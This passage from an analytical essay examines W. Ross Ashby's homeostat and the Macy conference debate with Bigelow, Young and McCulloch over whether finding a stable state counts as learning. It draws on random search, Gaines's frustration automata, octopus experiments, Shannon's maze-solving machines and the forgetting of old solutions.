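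In New York, Ashby had told Quastler that he knew of no way for an organism to find a favourable condition except random searching. His journal entry implies that an organism has other ways wherever its surroundings are regular enough to exploit, as nearly all natural surroundings are.

Some animals seem to use both. Quanta Magazine's *Random Search Wired Into Animals May Help Them Hunt* (2020) reports that sharks, fruit fly larvae and other species sometimes default to a Lévy walk, a random pattern of movement with many short steps and a few long ones. They appear to do this when they have no useful information to act on, though biologists have argued a good deal about the idea. *Random Foraging and Perceived Randomness* adds that random search can help even when the surroundings aren't really random, as long as the animal cannot predict them. If these accounts are right, random search is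 common in nature, as Ashby believed, but as a fallback for when an animal has no cue to follow, such as the smell of blood for a shark.

### Keeping partial successes

Where the stable settings are scattered, avoiding repeats can at best halve the average search time. Ashby described a change, unrelated to the order of the trials, that shortens the search far more.

Ashby began with a difficulty for his own theory. Suppose an animal needs one internal arrangement that suits several environments, and any given arrangement has a one in ten chance of suiting each of them. If finding an arrangement for one environment takes a second on average, finding one that suits three takes about a minute and a half, and finding one that suits twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. "Success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure", he wrote, and he concluded that our brains evidently do not work this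 way.

Ashby then compared three ways a system of a thousand variables might become stable, giving each variable an even chance of becoming stable in any second. If all thousand must succeed in the same second, the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. If the variables work one at a time and each stays stable once it succeeds, the average wait is 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If they all work at once and each stays stable once it succeeds, the wait is only seconds.

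Ashby's printed figures for the second and third cases, about eight minutes and half a second, do not follow from his own formulas, which give 33 minutes for the second case and two seconds for the third. Even two seconds is too short, because the whole system has to wait for its slowest variable, which takes about eleven seconds on average. The corrected times are still negligible compared with the 10²⁹¹ centuries in the first case.

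Ashby's example for readers without mathematics was a person at the roadside watching the last digits of number plates. To see ten cars in a row ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the watcher would need to wait for about ten billion cars. If the watcher can wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, regardless of the cars in between, a hundred cars are enough on average, though Ashby put it at about fifty. Crystals grow in the second way. A visible crystal contains billions of molecules, which would never all fall into place at once, but each molecule that happens to arrive in the right position can stay there while others join it.

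The same arithmetic applies to the homeostat's switches. Suppose each of the four has one correct position, and a signal shows when a switch has reached it. Random search then needs an average of 25 trials per switch, or 100 in all, and systematic search needs 13 per switch, or 52 in all. Without the signal, random search needs an average of 390,625 trials and systematic search needs 195,313. Leaving each switch in its correct position once it is found makes both methods nearly four thousand times faster, while changing from random to systematic search makes the search only about twice as fast.

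A search can keep its partial successes only if something shows which part has succeeded and later changes don't undo it. The homeostat met neither condition, because each of its units acted on all the others. Its failure to keep what it had found therefore mattered much more than the random order of its trials.

### Problems that defeat every fixed routine

This arithmetic assumes that the right settings don't change during the search. In some problems, the right action depends on what the searcher has just done, and a random element can then achieve something that no fixed routine can. Gaines (1974), in *The role of randomness in cybernetic systems*, discusses a regulator with much the same job as Ashby's animal. It has to bring a system into an acceptable condition and keep it there, and the only information it gets is whether the condition is acceptable now. A solution always exists,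 but for any deterministic regulator with a finite number of internal states, there is a system of this kind that it will never bring under control.

While the regulator is failing, it keeps receiving the same signal. Because it has finitely many states, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle of actions. Someone who knows the cycle can construct a system that none of these actions would correct but any other action would. Gaines calls such a system a frustration automaton.

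Suppose a regulator has two buttons, and the system it controls will settle as soon as the same button is pressed twice in a row. A regulator that alternates between left and right for as long as it fails will never succeed. One that tosses a coin before each press will succeed after three presses on average. A more elaborate routine could solve this problem, but it would fail on some other system.

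Gaines reports that a regulator with only two internal states can handle every problem in the class if it acts partly by chance. In one such design, the regulator chooses actions at random in a searching state and leaves the system alone in a resting state. It moves from searching to resting by chance, and any sign of failure sends it back. It has no fixed cycle of actions, so it cannot get stuck in one that fails. Randomness reduces the memory the regulator needs. A deterministic regulator can do as well if its memory has no limit, because it can then work through longer and longer sequences of actions.

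His everyday example is levelling a bowl of sand. A machine with a fine probe could push the grains down one at a time, but it would need to know where the high spots were and plan its route among them. Tapping the bowl at random is much easier and requires only a signal when the sand is level enough.

Chance also helps when identical machines compete. Suppose two machines need the same resource, and one can get it only if the other does not claim it at the same moment. If both run the same deterministic program from the same starting state, they will always claim it together or hold back together, so neither will ever get it. If each instead decides independently, with a 50% chance of claiming it in each round, exactly one will claim it in half the rounds, and one will get it in two rounds on average.

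Random search also doesn't have to be hopelessly slow on such problems. Suppose a lock opens after ten correct binary inputs in a row and resets after any mistake. By Gaines's formulas, opening it takes about two thousand random inputs on average. A fixed sequence guaranteed to open it must contain at least about a thousand.

Gaines describes the homeostat as "a beautiful example" of his principle, which is hard to reconcile with what Ashby told Wiesner. If the machine's switching was determinate, a suitable environment could trap it. With all four needles out of range, it would follow a circuit of 25 settings, which is the sort of cycle Gaines had in mind. (His theorem doesn't strictly cover the homeostat, whose needles move continuously.) Small irregularities in real relays would probably shake the machine out of such a cycle, but it would then be escaping through the kind of chance that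 Ashby had denied it used.

Random search has a real advantage over systematic search when the environment behaves like a frustration automaton, adjusting itself to defeat the searcher's routine. The claim that random search has no advantage is therefore wrong. How much the advantage matters in practice depends on how often environments behave this way. Sand and weather don't, but an opponent in a game does, for example by learning to counter an opening that a player uses too often.

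### The mechanical chess player

In his second talk, "Mechanical Chess Player", Ashby asked whether a machine could play better chess than its designer. He argued that any moves better than the designer's had to come from a random source. The reasoning is that a machine which only carries out its designer's instructions can contain nothing better than the designer put there. In the discussion, Wiesner used the example of shuffled cards, and Bigelow maintained that randomness adds no information. Bateson observed that noise now had a different role. In Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, noise corrupts a message on its way to the receiver, whereas in Ashby's proposal it was to supply the moves.

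Shuffled cards are a good test of Bigelow's claim. By Shannon's measure, the order of a well-shuffled pack contains about 226 bits of information, because a person would need about that many yes-or-no questions to find it out. But none of that information is about chess. If someone wrote a legal move on each card and drew one, the draw would give no hint of whether the move was good. Bigelow was right in the sense that matters to a chess player, because a random source widens the choice of moves but something else has to select the good ones.

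Ashby himself mainly emphasized choosing among answers in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), where he points out that a long enough random sequence contains the answer to every problem. The formula cos²x + sin²x = 1 has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 characters, 73 binary digits are enough to write it. Ashby treated each left or right turn of a colliding molecule as a binary digit, and calculated that a cubic centimetre of air produces the formula more than a hundred thousand times a second. The air produces false formulas just as readily, and so does a doodling child, who becomes a mathematician by learning to leave the false ones out.

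Ashby then answered the objection that a machine built to select can select only what its designer made it select. He argued that selection can take place in two stages. A man who hesitates between two plumbers and decides on one makes a selection of one bit. His secretary, who then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, makes a selection of 15.6 bits. Similarly, a gardener picks a sieve, and the sieve separates the stones from the soil. Ashby had specified only that the homeostat's needles should be stable at the centre, and the machine selected a combination that met this condition from some 300,000 that he had never examined.

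This answer is convincing, but it doesn't require chance. A chess position typically has about thirty legal moves, and a machine can go through them in order, including the one its designer would have overlooked. Ashby's own machine is evidence against him, because by his account to Wiesner it was determinate, yet it found settings he had not foreseen. Ashby would say that the table of random numbers had supplied the variety beforehand, and he suggested that anyone who thought the variety still came from the designer could connect a noisy vacuum tube to the machine. But switches with evenly spaced values would also have contained stable combinations unknown to him. Designers often fail to foresee what follows from their own rules, so a machine can surprise them without a source of noise.

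Ashby also published "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?" in 1952. The article disputed the argument from design, which infers the existence of God from the supposed truth that nothing can show more design than its maker put into it. Roger Conant, introducing a reprint of a later Ashby paper, summarised the article as arguing that a machine can come to show more design than it was given if it can use information from its own experience, so that its environment becomes in effect a second designer. This is a better argument than the one from randomness, because a machine that changes its play after losing games gets information from its opponents, and Bigelow's remark about noise does not apply to that information.

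### How machines came to outplay their designers

In the introduction to that reprint, Conant wrote that computers did outplay their programmers, and that a program had just beaten the world champion at backgammon. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied little on chance. It examined some 200 million positions a second and judged them largely by rules that its engineers and their chess advisers had worked out. None of the engineers could have beaten Kasparov. Their machine found better moves than theirs by methodical search, so Ashby was wrong that such moves had to come from a random source.

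In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. A neural network proposed promising moves, a search looked further into them, and the program used the results of the games to improve the network. During training, the program added noise to the network's move probabilities so that it would sometimes try moves the network rated poorly. The noise contained no information about chess, as Bigelow would have pointed out, but it led the program into positions from which it could learn.

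Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, combines variation, selection and learned proposals outside games. A language model suggests changes to a computer program, automatic tests score each version, and the system keeps good versions as starting points for further changes. It found a procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. The model's suggestions are partly random, and the tests select among them without anyone foreseeing the result, much as Ashby had hoped. But the model has learned from a great deal of existing code which changes are likely to work, whereas random strings of characters would almost never form a program that ran at all. AlphaEvolve therefore supports Ashby's view of what variation and selection can achieve, but also Bigelow's view that the useful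 information does not come from chance.

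## Does finding a stable state count as learning?

The homeostat's search ends at a setting where the needles settle, whatever order it tries the settings in. Late in Ashby's session, Bigelow asked in what way this "random discovery of an equilibrium" was comparable to learning. Ashby answered, "I don't think it matters. Your opinion is as good as mine." Bigelow said that an animal in a maze does something people call learning, then asked what this machine did that was like it.

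Wiesner remarked that Shannon's mechanical mouse came close to being a learning machine, and Bigelow said this was the point. He granted that the homeostat found a solution and didn't mind what Ashby called it, but he wondered "why finding a solution necessarily implies that it learns anything". Ashby replied that the word learning, used objectively and without appeal to introspection, was "based on observations of this sort of thing happening".

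Ashby had treated the word "think" in the same way a few years before. According to *The Thinking Machine*, Time magazine's report on the homeostat, he said that the machine really thought, at least in the sense that it acted on its own when its situation changed. In both cases he took a word that people usually connect with a mind, kept only the part of its meaning that an onlooker could observe, and applied it to his machine.

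Ashby's first answer, that it didn't matter whether the process was called learning, was partly fair. He had written *Design for a Brain* to explain the origin of adaptive behaviour, and an explanation of that could be right whatever the process was called. But he also meant to explain how a kitten comes to behave sensibly around a fire, and a kitten that had to start again at every fire would make little progress towards that.

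### Solving a problem once

Principia Cybernetica Web's *Learning*, an entry in an online dictionary of cybernetics, distinguishes three things that the speakers conflated. It defines learning as growing success in a fixed environment, adaptation as change in response to a changing environment, and problem solving as deciding how to get from the present state to a desired one. By these definitions, the homeostat adapts, and Bigelow was right that finding a solution is not in itself learning.

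Edward Thorndike's experiments of 1898 show why the number of trials matters. Thorndike, an American psychologist, shut hungry cats in crates that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. A cat would claw and bite at the bars until it happened to work the catch. Thorndike then put it back in the crate repeatedly, and its escape time fell from minutes to seconds. His evidence of learning was this improvement over later trials. A homeostat that has just reached its first stable setting has done roughly what the cat does in its first escape, before any improvement can be seen.

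Bigelow's phrase "learns anything" also raises the question of what the machine could have learned. A rat in a maze learns the route to the food, and an experimenter who knows the route can check. Ashby did not think a brain had a single right answer of this kind to find. According to the summary on ashby.info (1942), he had argued in his journal ten years earlier that there is "usually no such thing as the right solution", and that any organisation will do if it puts the equilibrium where we want it. He needed this to explain how a million neurons could get into a suitable arrangement. But it makes it harder to say what a homeostat has learned by the end of a search, beyond the fact that its final setting works in the present situation.

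### Young's objection

The zoologist J. Z. Young objected that the homeostat did not show a change of state. He thought anything that learns must have "different properties" afterwards. Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently after it has learned something. Bigelow said yes, and Ashby replied, "Well, the homeostat behaves differently."

Young seems to have been wrong about the machine. Its uniselectors move to new positions and stay there, although someone who watched only the needles would see no lasting change, because they return to the centre. In the reversal demonstration, the uniselectors' new positions were why needle 1 moved the opposite way when the operator repeated the same push. Ashby could have met Young's criterion by pointing to the uniselectors.

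Ashby relied on the change in behaviour to argue that the homeostat learns, but his argument has a gap. Bigelow had agreed that anything that learns behaves differently afterwards. Ashby needed the converse, that anything that behaves differently afterwards has learned. This doesn't follow, just as a fever alone doesn't show that someone has measles, even though everyone with measles has a fever.

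Even what Bigelow agreed to needs qualifying. The textbook chapter *Defining Learning* distinguishes learning from performance, since a person may know how to clean a room and still not do it. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end, and the rats improved very little. Food appeared on the eleventh day, and by the next day they were making as few errors as rats that had found food there all along. They must have learned a good deal about the maze while their behaviour barely showed it.

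Ashby's criterion can accommodate these rats if it covers what a system would do as well as what it does. A system then meets the criterion if it would now respond differently to at least one situation. This brings his criterion close to Young's, except that Young's also covers changes that have no effect on behaviour, such as a new coat of paint, which Young can hardly have intended.

### What Young measured in the octopus

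Young's own research used a much stricter standard than the one he stated. At the same conference he spoke on discrimination and learning in the octopus, which he and his colleague Brian Boycott had been training at the zoological station in Naples. The octopus sat in a shelter at one end of a tank, and the experimenter lowered a crab into the other end. The octopus came out, seized the crab and ate it. On other trials the experimenter showed a white square with the crab and gave the octopus an electric shock if it attacked. After some days, the octopus still attacked a crab shown alone but stayed in its shelter when the square was there.

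The trials with the crab alone are essential because the electric shocks might have changed the octopus's behavior simply by injuring it. An injured octopus would probably be slow to attack any crab. One that attacks a crab alone but leaves a crab shown with the square must have kept something about the square and what followed from ignoring it. Decades later, Young still described memory in these terms, writing in *Computation in the Learning System of Cephalopods* that the octopus's memory systems find associations between the signals of events and their consequences.

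In an experiment from the 1950s, an octopus attacked crabs on only four of the first ten occasions and on every occasion after that. Its attacks took 19, 6, 31, 15, 24, 17, 10, 7, 10, 5, 2 and 3 seconds. The first six average about 19 seconds and the last six about 6. If the order of these times were random, the last six would be at least this much faster than the first six about once in 230 shuffles. The figures come from one animal, which may partly have been getting used to its tank, but a biologist would infer learning from this kind of record.

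Biologists could also look for where the change was stored. They removed the vertical lobe, a structure at the top of the octopus's brain, and trained the animals to tell objects apart by touch. These octopuses needed many more trials than intact ones when the trials were an hour apart, but did nearly as well when the gap was only five minutes. The operation had mainly damaged their ability to carry a result over from one trial to the next. Shomrat, Zarrella and colleagues later found that the lobe affects how quickly an octopus learns in the short term, and that lasting strengthening of the lobe's nerve connections helps form long-term memories (*The Octopus Vertical Lobe Modulates Short-Term Learning Rate*, 2008).

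### The ball bearing in the box

Bigelow replied to Ashby that a ball bearing in a box with a hole in the bottom will fall through if you keep banging the box. In Ashby's sense, he said, this is a way of learning.

The box is a good example because it follows the same arithmetic as a blind search. In both cases, trials continue until one produces a condition that lasts. If each bang has a one in twenty chance of sending the bearing through the hole, Ashby's formula for the average number of trials gives 20 bangs. Once the bearing is out, the box behaves differently, since it no longer rattles, and has different properties, since it weighs less. It satisfies both Ashby's criterion and Young's, but nobody thinks it has learned anything.

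The box doesn't get any better at losing its bearing. If someone puts the bearing back, the average is 20 bangs again. In 1983, the economist and AI researcher Herbert Simon defined learning by this kind of improvement. NUS's *CS 3243* (2004), a set of university lecture slides, gives his definition as adaptive changes that enable a system to do the same task, or another from the same population, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time". Stanford University's *What is artificial intelligence (AI)?* has a looser version, in which any change counts if it lets the system do better "the second time".

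Hermann Ebbinghaus, who studied his own memory in the 1880s by learning lists of nonsense syllables, had already found a way to measure this. He learned a list, waited, learned it again, and worked out how much effort he had saved. If T₁ is the number of trials needed the first time and T₂ the number needed the second time, the saving is

(T₁ − T₂)/T₁

A rat that needs ten trials to learn a maze and two to relearn it has saved 80 per cent of the trials. For the box, T₁ and T₂ both average 20, so relearning saves nothing on average.

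A single comparison can mislead, though, because the number of bangs varies so much. The bearing falls out sooner on the second occasion about 49 per cent of the time, later equally often, and after the same number of bangs in the remaining cases. If each box were judged on one comparison, nearly half would seem to have learned. To count as learning, the improvement has to hold up over repeated trials, as it did with Thorndike's cats.

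Pitts said that the homeostat was "a bit better than that", and when Bigelow asked whether he considered it a learning device as it stood, he said that he did. The earlier worked example of two units supports his view well, because the homeostat handles the same disturbance better the second time. At the unstable setting, a small push sends the second needle out to its limit, and the uniselector steps to a stable setting. When someone gives the needle the same push again, it swings back to the centre.

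This is possible because the homeostat has switches as well as needles. An experimenter can return the needles to their starting positions without changing the switches, just as one can carry a rat back to the start of a maze without altering its brain. The box has nothing that corresponds to the switches. The bearing's position is both the result and the only record of it, so putting the bearing back erases that record.

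### A machine that breaks

Ashby's 1945 paper "The Physical Origin of Adaptation by Trial and Error" gives some idea of how much his reply to Young would count as learning. In it, he described trial and error as a process that starts only when conditions are hostile, continues as long as they remain so, and stops when a trial succeeds. He claimed that this process was "an elemental and fundamental property of all matter", not something peculiar to living things.

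Ashby defended this claim with an unusual account of what happens when a machine breaks. He defined a machine as a collection of parts that change over time and act on one another in a determinate and known way. A machine that breaks becomes a different machine with a new organisation, because its parts now act on one another differently. Suppose certain conditions make a machine break, and it can break in an indefinitely large number of ways. Whenever its behaviour takes it into one of those conditions, it breaks and its organisation changes. It can stop changing only when it has an organisation whose behaviour avoids those conditions. Ashby concluded that such a machine would inevitably arrive at one.

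The homeostat settles into a stable state a bit like boxes in the back of a van. At each sharp bend the boxes slide into a new arrangement, until they happen to wedge against one another and stay put. The homeostat's uniselectors also change its arrangement until it is stable, but they are more convenient because a switch can step thousands of times without damage. Success isn't inevitable, however. Just as the boxes may be smashed, the machine may go round in a cycle of bad arrangements or run out of ways to break before it reaches a good one.

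The theory therefore requires a large supply of possible changes and a condition that triggers them. Ashby's reply to Young required only different behaviour, which a single damaging break can produce. A clock with a snapped spring behaves differently and has different properties, so it would count as having learned by the criterion Ashby put to Bigelow. Ashby's book described learning as a change that usually makes behaviour better. If he had kept the word "better" in his question, the criterion would have excluded the clock but not the homeostat.

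But "better" depends on the task. When a fuse melts, it protects the wires from the surge that melted it, and at the next surge the wires don't heat up at all. The circuit does much better the second time if its task is only to keep the wires cool, but worse if it also has to keep the lights on. We can't use Simon's criterion to decide whether the fuse has learned until we specify what the fuse is for.

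Learning doesn't always improve performance at a task, either. Gunawardena's *Learning Outside Brain* includes habituation among the forms of learning. In habituation, an animal responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. A snail that draws in its horns when someone taps its shell may stop doing so after many harmless taps. Its muscles might be tired, which an observer can check by touching it somewhere else. If it responds at full strength, its muscles are working and it has stopped responding only to the taps. Similar evidence rules out fatigue in the octopus, which still attacks a crab without the square.

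### Storing something about the task

Bigelow accepted without hesitation that Shannon's mouse learned. The mouse ran through a maze by trial and error, and relays under the floor stored directions that took it straight to the goal on its next run. Defining learning as storing something about a task that the system can use again would explain why Bigelow accepted the mouse but not the homeostat, though nobody at the meeting proposed that definition.

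The test is whether a different task would have left a different trace. A different maze would have left different directions in the relays. The ball bearing ends up on the floor whichever corner of the box has the hole, so its position doesn't show where the hole is. The homeostat again does better than the box, because in the reversal demonstration the uniselector positions that would work depended on how the operator had set the commutator. Anyone who read the uniselectors afterwards could work out that setting.

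The homeostat stores little information about its environment. Suppose a fraction p of its settings is stable in any given environment, and each setting is stable in the same fraction p of possible environments. A setting that survives the search then carries log₂(1/p) bits of information about the environment. If half the settings are stable, as was roughly true in the reversal demonstration, that is one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. If one setting in ten thousand is stable, it is about 13 bits.

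Storing information isn't enough for learning either. A piece of wax with the impression of a key stores something about a lock, and a locksmith can use it to open that lock. But the wax hasn't learned anything, apparently because it didn't try the lock and doesn't use the impression. The homeostat, by contrast, reaches its setting through its own trials, and that setting governs how it responds to the next push.

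The table applies the four criteria to Bigelow's box, the clock with the snapped spring, the homeostat, Shannon's mouse and a rat that has run a maze several times.

| Criterion | Box | Clock | Homeostat | Mouse | Rat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has different properties afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does better on a second trial | No | No | Yes, if its surroundings stay the same | Yes, in the same maze | Yes |
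| Stores something about the task and uses it again | No | No | Yes, its present setting | Yes, the route | Yes |

Neither Ashby's criterion nor Young's distinguishes any of the five from the others. If learning means doing better on a second trial, or storing something about the task, then the homeostat learns and the box and the clock don't. Bigelow's example therefore refutes Ashby's criterion but doesn't show that the homeostat fails to learn.

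### What behaviour can show

Ashby was right that an outside observer has only behaviour to go on. Psychologists had said that rats learn mazes without knowing what the rats experience. If someone had claimed that the homeostat couldn't learn because it had no inner experience of learning, Ashby's answer would have been a good one.

Bigelow's objection was different. An experimenter can tell a rat from a box of ball bearings by their behaviour, without introspection, by putting each back at the start, counting the trials, changing the signal and seeing what happens. Ashby argued as if the only alternative to private experience was the bare fact that something had changed, but an observer can learn much more than that from behaviour.

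Ashby's book contains better evidence, a demonstration in which he trained the homeostat by a kind of punishment. The operator pushed the needle of one unit and watched the needle of a second. If the second needle moved the same way as the first, which was the forbidden response, the operator forced the needle of a third unit past its limit, and this set the uniselectors moving. The machine gave the forbidden response on the first two tests, and the operator punished it both times. On the next three tests, the second needle moved the opposite way from the first.

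This resembles Young's procedure with the shocks, and it is much closer to what Bigelow wanted than a needle returning to the centre. On repeated tests, the machine gave the wrong response before training and the right one afterwards, and the consequences of its responses caused the change. But the task was easy. If about half of all settings give the required direction, the machine will often need no more than two punishments. The demonstration also used only one signal, whereas an octopus had to attack in one case and hold back in another.

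### One maze and one pond

McCulloch then asked Bigelow whether he considered Shannon's mouse a learning device. Bigelow answered "Surely". McCulloch replied that the homeostat was a learning device "in just that sense", because the mouse learns how to run one maze.

This is a better argument than Ashby's because it starts from a machine that Bigelow already accepted. If learning one task is enough for the mouse, Bigelow could not object that the homeostat copes with only one environment at a time. He could still have pointed out that the mouse retains more about its task, since a route through a maze contains a choice at every junction, while the homeostat in the reversal demonstration retained about one bit. But that is a difference of degree, and Bigelow had been asking whether the homeostat learned anything at all.

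Bateson asked Hutchinson, an ecologist, about an environment that consists largely of other organisms. He wanted to know whether the learning of Ashby's machine was approximately the same sort as the learning shown by an ecological system. "Yes, definitely it is", said Hutchinson. Earlier in the session Hutchinson had denied that the machine searched as an ant does, but the two answers are consistent. An ant looks for sugar by moving about and sensing what is near it. A community of species has no senses of its own. It keeps changing, as some of its members die out or multiply, until it reaches a mixture that can persist.

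A pond can even pass the stricter tests. Suppose a farmer treats one with copper sulphate to kill the algae. The most sensitive algae die, the tolerant ones multiply, and a second dose of the same strength kills fewer. The pond has "done better" the second time, and its mixture of algae carries information about the poison. But no single alga need have become more tolerant. The pond changed because tolerant algae replaced sensitive ones, much as one setting replaces another in the homeostat. Saying that the pond has learned means regarding it as a single thing that lasts while its algae come and go. The homeostat is easier to regard this way, because its four metal boxes keep all their parts while their switches turn.

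## What the homeostat kept and what it lost

A homeostat keeps nothing from its past except the positions of its four switches. How much of an earlier success it keeps depends on what makes the switches move again.

### Training by punishment

In the training demonstration, two punishments changed how the second needle responded to the first. Ashby acted as the trainer, but he remarked that a sheet of glass could serve the same purpose. A pike in an aquarium hit such a sheet every time it dashed at the minnows on the other side, so every attempt was punished. A trainer who follows a fixed rule is part of the machine's environment, and a response that brings punishment makes the whole system unstable, as a reversed wire does.

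The homeostat keeps the trained response after the trainer leaves, because the switches stay where they are. But if an unrelated disturbance later drives a needle out of range, the switches will start stepping again, and with nobody there to punish the forbidden response, they may well stop at a setting that produces it.

Ashby separated training from the conditioning that Pavlov had studied. Pavlov's dogs got food after the buzzer whatever they did, whereas in training the outcome depends on the response. An experiment by the psychologist Elmer Culler and his colleagues used both. They sounded a tone and shocked a dog's leg, and after a few sessions the tone alone made the dog struggle and pull the leg back. They then gave the shock only if the dog failed to raise its foot at the tone. The struggling soon narrowed to a precise bend of the leg.

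The homeostat could apparently show conditioning too. In *Volume 12 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, which runs into 1950, Ashby (1949) recorded a conditioned reflex "demonstrated on the homeostat". In a summary a few pages later, he treated such a reflex in an ultrastable system as a change of resting state, meaning that the system settles in a new state and responds from there.

### One setting for two conditions

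Another experiment tested whether the machine could cope with two alternating environments. The operator reversed one commutator from time to time, so that the same push then had the opposite effect. The first reversal made the machine unstable, and its uniselector moved. The second position it reached happened to be stable with the commutator in either direction, so later reversals caused no more switching. A setting that is stable in only one condition lasts only until the next reversal, so the machine keeps switching until it reaches one that is stable in both.

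The earlier example of two units shows what such a setting is like. There the first unit acted on the second with strength a, the second acted on the first with strength 2, and the pair was stable when a was below 0.5. If the operator reverses the second unit's action, the 2 becomes −2 and the rates of growth become

λ = −1 ± √(−2a)

The pair is now stable when a is above −0.5. If a can lie anywhere between −1 and +1, the pair is stable under each condition for three quarters of these values, but it is stable under both only for the half between −0.5 and +0.5.

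These are the weak values. With a = −1, the needles settle quickly before the reversal but run away after it. With a = −0.4, the machine has reached a compromise. The needles settle in both conditions, but slowly after the reversal, when a deviation takes about 6.6 units of time to halve, compared with 0.7 before.

Ashby found the same tendency toward weak responses when he repeatedly pushed one needle through a fixed angle. A uniselector controlled how strongly this push affected a second needle. While the effect was large, the second needle crossed its limit and the uniselector moved to a new setting. After four changes the effect was small, and the uniselector stayed at that setting. Ashby offered this as an explanation of habituation. It also means the homeostat tends to keep settings that make it less responsive when it is disturbed repeatedly.

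He compared the alternating conditions to those facing a cat that must catch both mice, which run into corners, and birds, which fly upwards. A cat built like the homeostat would need a single way of hunting that worked on both. Such solutions exist. A snake's way of moving, for example, works in both undergrowth and water. But real cats can stalk a mouse one way and a bird another, and Ashby's arithmetic had shown that the wait for one arrangement that suits everything soon becomes hopelessly long.

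### How a new solution erases an old one

If the homeostat adapts to environment A, then to B, and then meets A again, it has no solution ready unless the setting that suits B happens to suit A as well. In work published the same year as the New York meeting, Ashby wrote that it does not even adapt to A faster than before, so it shows no saving by Ebbinghaus's measure. He contrasted it with a child, who does not forget two times two on learning two times three.

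The loss occurred in a run with three units. Bars across the troughs made unit 1 interact with unit 2 when its needle was on one side of the centre, and with unit 3 when it was on the other. The uniselector in unit 1 controlled how both neighbours acted on it. The uniselector started at a position that was unstable with unit 2. The second position was stable with unit 2 but unstable with unit 3. The third was stable with unit 3 but unstable with unit 2 again. The fourth also failed, and the fifth was stable with both.

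At its second position, the machine had one good connection and one bad one. A single switch carried both, so the step that replaced the bad connection also replaced the good one.

In the full machine the damage can spread further, because a needle that runs away sends a growing current to the other three units. If this pushes their needles past 45 degrees, their switches step as well, even though their connections may have been fine.

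Ashby wanted to copy the living brain, so he thought a model was better if it failed where brains fail. People do lose some old learning when they learn something new. The German psychologists Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker found that people who rested for half an hour after a lesson recalled 56 per cent of it, while those who spent the half-hour learning something else recalled 26 per cent. The homeostat, however, lost all of its old learning, and Ashby listed this among its marked differences from a brain.

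Later simulations had the same difficulty. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a simulated neural network on sums that add one, then on sums that add two, and it soon failed at the sums it had learned first. The network stored all its sums in the same connections. In 2000 Ezequiel Di Paolo simulated light-seeking robots with a rule close to Ashby's, under which a nerve cell's connections changed only while its activity was outside a set range. When he swapped the left and right light sensors, robots that had approached the light moved away from it, and some later recovered. During a recovery, the rule has no way to save the old connections for later use.

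### Shannon's maze-solving machines

Claude Shannon, whose mouse Bigelow had accepted as a learner, built two maze-solving machines. According to Sugimoto's *クロード・シャノンの迷路探索機* ("Claude Shannon's Maze-Solving Machines", 2010), the first moved a metal "finger" through the maze, and the second was the better-known mouse. Shannon's published account describes the finger, which he had demonstrated at the eighth Macy conference in March 1951.

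The maze had 25 squares and movable walls. For each square, relays stored which of four directions the finger had last taken to leave it. When exploring, the finger first tried to leave a square in the direction a quarter-turn from the stored one. If it hit a wall, it went back to the middle of the square and tried the next direction round. When it got out, the new direction replaced the stored one. After reaching the goal, the finger tried the stored direction first in each square.

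This takes the finger straight to the goal because the record no longer includes blind alleys. Suppose the finger goes east from square P into Q, north from Q into a dead end, back south into Q, and then east from Q to the goal. The relays for Q first held "north", but "east" replaced it, so on the next run the finger goes east from both P and Q.

The stored directions can't lead the finger round in a circle, either. If the finger last left one square for a neighbour, it must have last left that neighbour later, unless the neighbour was the goal. Each stored direction therefore leads either to the goal or to a square that the finger last left at a later time, so a path that follows the directions can't return to an earlier square.

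That argument holds only while the walls stay put. After someone moves a wall, the finger may have to detour into squares whose directions were recorded before the change, and these can send it in a loop. Shannon's machine counted its moves, and if it had not reached the goal after a certain number, it went back to exploring and replaced the old directions with new ones.

*"Theseus" Maze-Solving Mouse*, a page on the later machine, reproduces a 1952 report that the mouse took two minutes to learn a maze and then, on a second run, reached its "cheese" in 12 to 15 seconds, cutting its time by nearly nine tenths.

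### McCulloch's comparison

McCulloch claimed that the homeostat learns in exactly the sense that Shannon's mouse does, and for a single task he was right. The machines are also alike in that neither can keep two solutions at once, though McCulloch did not spell this out. If the mouse learns a second maze, the new directions replace the old ones in every square it visits. When it returns to the first maze, it has to explore again, except in squares where the two routes agree.

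The comparison between Shannon's machine and the homeostat fails when only part of a task changes. Shannon's machine reads the relays for one square at a time, and writing a new direction for that square doesn't change the other 24. If a wall moves near the start, much of the route beyond it may still be good. The homeostat's connections all act at once, and a single bad one can set off switching that replaces good ones.

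Capacity is not the main difference. Fifty relays, two to a square, can store 50 bits, while the homeostat's 390,625 settings amount to about 18.6 bits. But a homeostat with eleven more switches would have more capacity than the relays and would still lose its old solutions as readily as the original.

In Ashby's defence, Shannon had divided up his machine's environment himself. He knew that the machine would run in a maze and that what is right in one square need not be right in another, so he gave each square its own relays. The homeostat was built without any such information about its environment. McCulloch's claim is fair if it concerns how the two machines reach a solution, but it gives the homeostat too much credit if it concerns how they keep one. Ashby needed a way for a machine to acquire divisions that its designer had not built in.

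### Parts that join and separate

Complete separation would prevent the loss. Ashby cites an experiment by the zoologist George Parker, who fed one side of a sea anemone's mouth pieces of meat alternating with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials, that side took only the meat. The other side still accepted both and had to learn for itself. Because nothing that happens on one side affects the other, each side keeps what it has learned but cannot use what the other has learned.

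An animal needs to combine its skills as well as keep them apart. Ashby's example is a learner-driver who sends the car towards the pavement whenever they change gear. With practice, changing gear stops affecting the steering. But on a sharp corner the driver must co-ordinate slowing down, changing gear and turning the wheel, so the separation has to be temporary.

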